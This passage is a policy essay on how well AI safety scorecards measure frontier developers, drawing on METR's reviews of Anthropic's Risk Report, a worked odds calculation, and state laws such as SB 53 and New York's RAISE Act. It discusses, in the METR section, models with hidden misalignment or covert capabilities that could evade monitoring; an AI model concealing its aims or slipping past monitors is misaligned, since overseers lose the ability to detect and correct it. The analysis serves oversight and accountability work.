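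The AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct more directly than SaferAI does. Its domain on risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, and its survey asks about financial and other ties between companies and their outside evaluators. Its reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Without such a procedure, a company can run a test properly and publish the result without reducing the risk. But the Future of Life Institute still has to take companies' official reports on trust, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

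### A sound conclusion without adequate evidence

METR, which evaluates AI models, has seen information that the scorecards' makers cannot. In October 2026 it published an assessment of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic supported its conclusion with several kinds of claims. Some were about ability, such as the claim that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the power to do harm without anyone noticing. Others were about the models' aims, where Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

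In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

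A scorecard with one item for "risk is low" would record a pass here and omit most of what the reviewers learned. The conclusion may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work, just as a hospital's perfect safety record doesn't show that its generator works if the hospital has never had a power cut. As models become more capable, the reason METR found most convincing will get weaker, and the argument for low risk will have to rely more on safeguards and training.

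The doubt about Anthropic's methods can be put in numbers. Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, which is odds of 9 to 1. A company's assessment then finds low risk. The odds change by the ratio between how often the method gives that answer when the risk really is low and how often it gives it when the risk is high:

new odds = old odds × P(finds low risk, if risk is low) ÷ P(finds low risk, if risk is high)

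| | Method that rarely misses a high risk | Method that usually misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds low risk when risk is low | 95% | 95% |
| Finds low risk when risk is high | 20% | 80% |
| New odds | 9 × 4.75 = 42.8 to 1 | 9 × 1.19 = 10.7 to 1 |
| Confidence that risk is low | 98% | 91% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a reassuring result from a weak method should hardly change anyone's mind. The same calculation applies to any scorecard item. If good and bad companies pass it equally often, a pass is no evidence of which kind a company is.

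Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed while the company checked the text. The right to veto still matters for any count of such reviews, because the count leaves out reviews that companies block.

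METR had better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, and METR could say whether the company had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A scorer would therefore need separate items for whether the danger was low and whether Anthropic judged its own threshold correctly.

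Outside reviews can also improve the documents that scorers read. METR (2026) examined the same subject in Anthropic's February report. In May it published both its original review and an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Both versions include an appendix on how they differ.

### The case for imperfect scorecards

A scorecard may improve companies' performance even if it measures that performance badly. Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat privacy and free expression, and it relies on what the companies disclose, much as the AI scorecards do. Lauren Kogen's study of the project, *From Statistics to Stories*, treats indices of this kind as communication tools for social change. If that is their purpose, it makes sense to ask who uses the figures and whether companies respond, as well as whether the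 figures are accurate.

Stelling and colleagues defend their scores partly on these grounds, citing research that suggests companies often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. Comparison also weakens excuses, because once one developer has published detailed danger thresholds, its competitors can't easily claim that nobody can do it yet.

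Some evidence from contracts suggests that poor ratings change behaviour when money depends on them. Air Force officials told GAO that one company lost a follow-on contract worth more than $1 billion, mainly because it had performed poorly on the previous one, and then changed its management and procedures. This is only one account, and it comes from the buyer. Losing a contract of that size is also a much stronger incentive than receiving a D+ from a non-profit.

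This defence is weaker than it seems because people under pressure improve whatever the scorers measure. Hospitals threatened with a bad star rating shortened waits but also altered records. A developer under pressure over its safety framework will probably improve the framework first, since editing a document is easier than slowing a release. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. Using a scorecard to apply pressure is therefore safest when people want the document itself, such as a model card that lets outside researchers see test results, and least safe when the document only describes something outsiders can't see.

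Scorecards can also help organise information, and Stein-Perlman mostly saw AI Lab Watch this way when he announced it on the forum LessWrong. He defended its percentages, arguing that a more cautious design would convey less, and said he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

No one answered the reader who asked what 37% would mean, but the question matters less if people use the percentages as an index to the evidence. One commenter praised the site because clicking on a score showed the reasons for it. A visitor who sees 5% beside 44% knows which two entries to compare, even if neither figure means anything on its own. The percentages no longer work as an index once a journalist or an investor copies the total without the evidence.

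### Legal duties that would let outsiders check

Three American states have passed laws that could reduce reliance on companies' own accounts. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

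| Duty | Law and timing | Step it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None directly, but it gives others a text to check conduct against |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53, in force | Whether the record matches what happened |
| Report critical safety incidents | SB 53, within 15 days, in force; RAISE Act, within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Whether the work reduced harm, though only where it visibly failed |
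| Undergo an annual independent audit | SB 315, from 2028 | Whether the record matches what happened, and how well the company did the work if auditors examine that too |

A duty to publish has more effect when breaking the published promise carries a penalty. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague wording also protects a company here, because a court cannot easily decide whether the company tested a model "as appropriate".

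Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker document of this kind, with no binding provisions on models used internally. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes this criticism and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed costly steps the company had taken, including SB 53. A scorer should state which of a company's documents the law can enforce, because promises in the other may depend only on the company's goodwill.

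Incident reports are the closest thing in these laws to evidence about harm, but counting them would be misleading. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a scorecard that rewarded low counts would reward poor monitoring. A fairer scorecard would measure how quickly a company reported each incident and whether it fixed the cause. Even a complete list of incidents would reveal little about catastrophes that have never happened, except where a near miss exposed a safeguard that didn't work.

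An audit could settle many of the doubts about records, because an auditor with access to internal files can see whether a company ran the tests it described and whether anyone acted on the results. The auditor would still need the technical skill to judge those tests and enough independence to report bad news. None of the duties in the table would show whether the scored items represent the unscored ones, since an auditor who checks a company against its own framework has no reason to look for risks the framework leaves out.

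Scorers can prepare for this evidence by recording how much support each pass has. In an invented case, a developer passes 20 of 30 items. Twelve passes rest on the company's word, six have outside confirmation that the work took place, and two have a controlled trial showing that the safeguard reduces harm. The pass rate is 67% if scorers accept the company's word, 27% if they count only passes checked by an outsider, and 7% if they count only those with evidence of an effect. If an audit later confirms that the work took place for five of the twelve unsupported passes, the 27% rises to 43% and the other two rates do not change.
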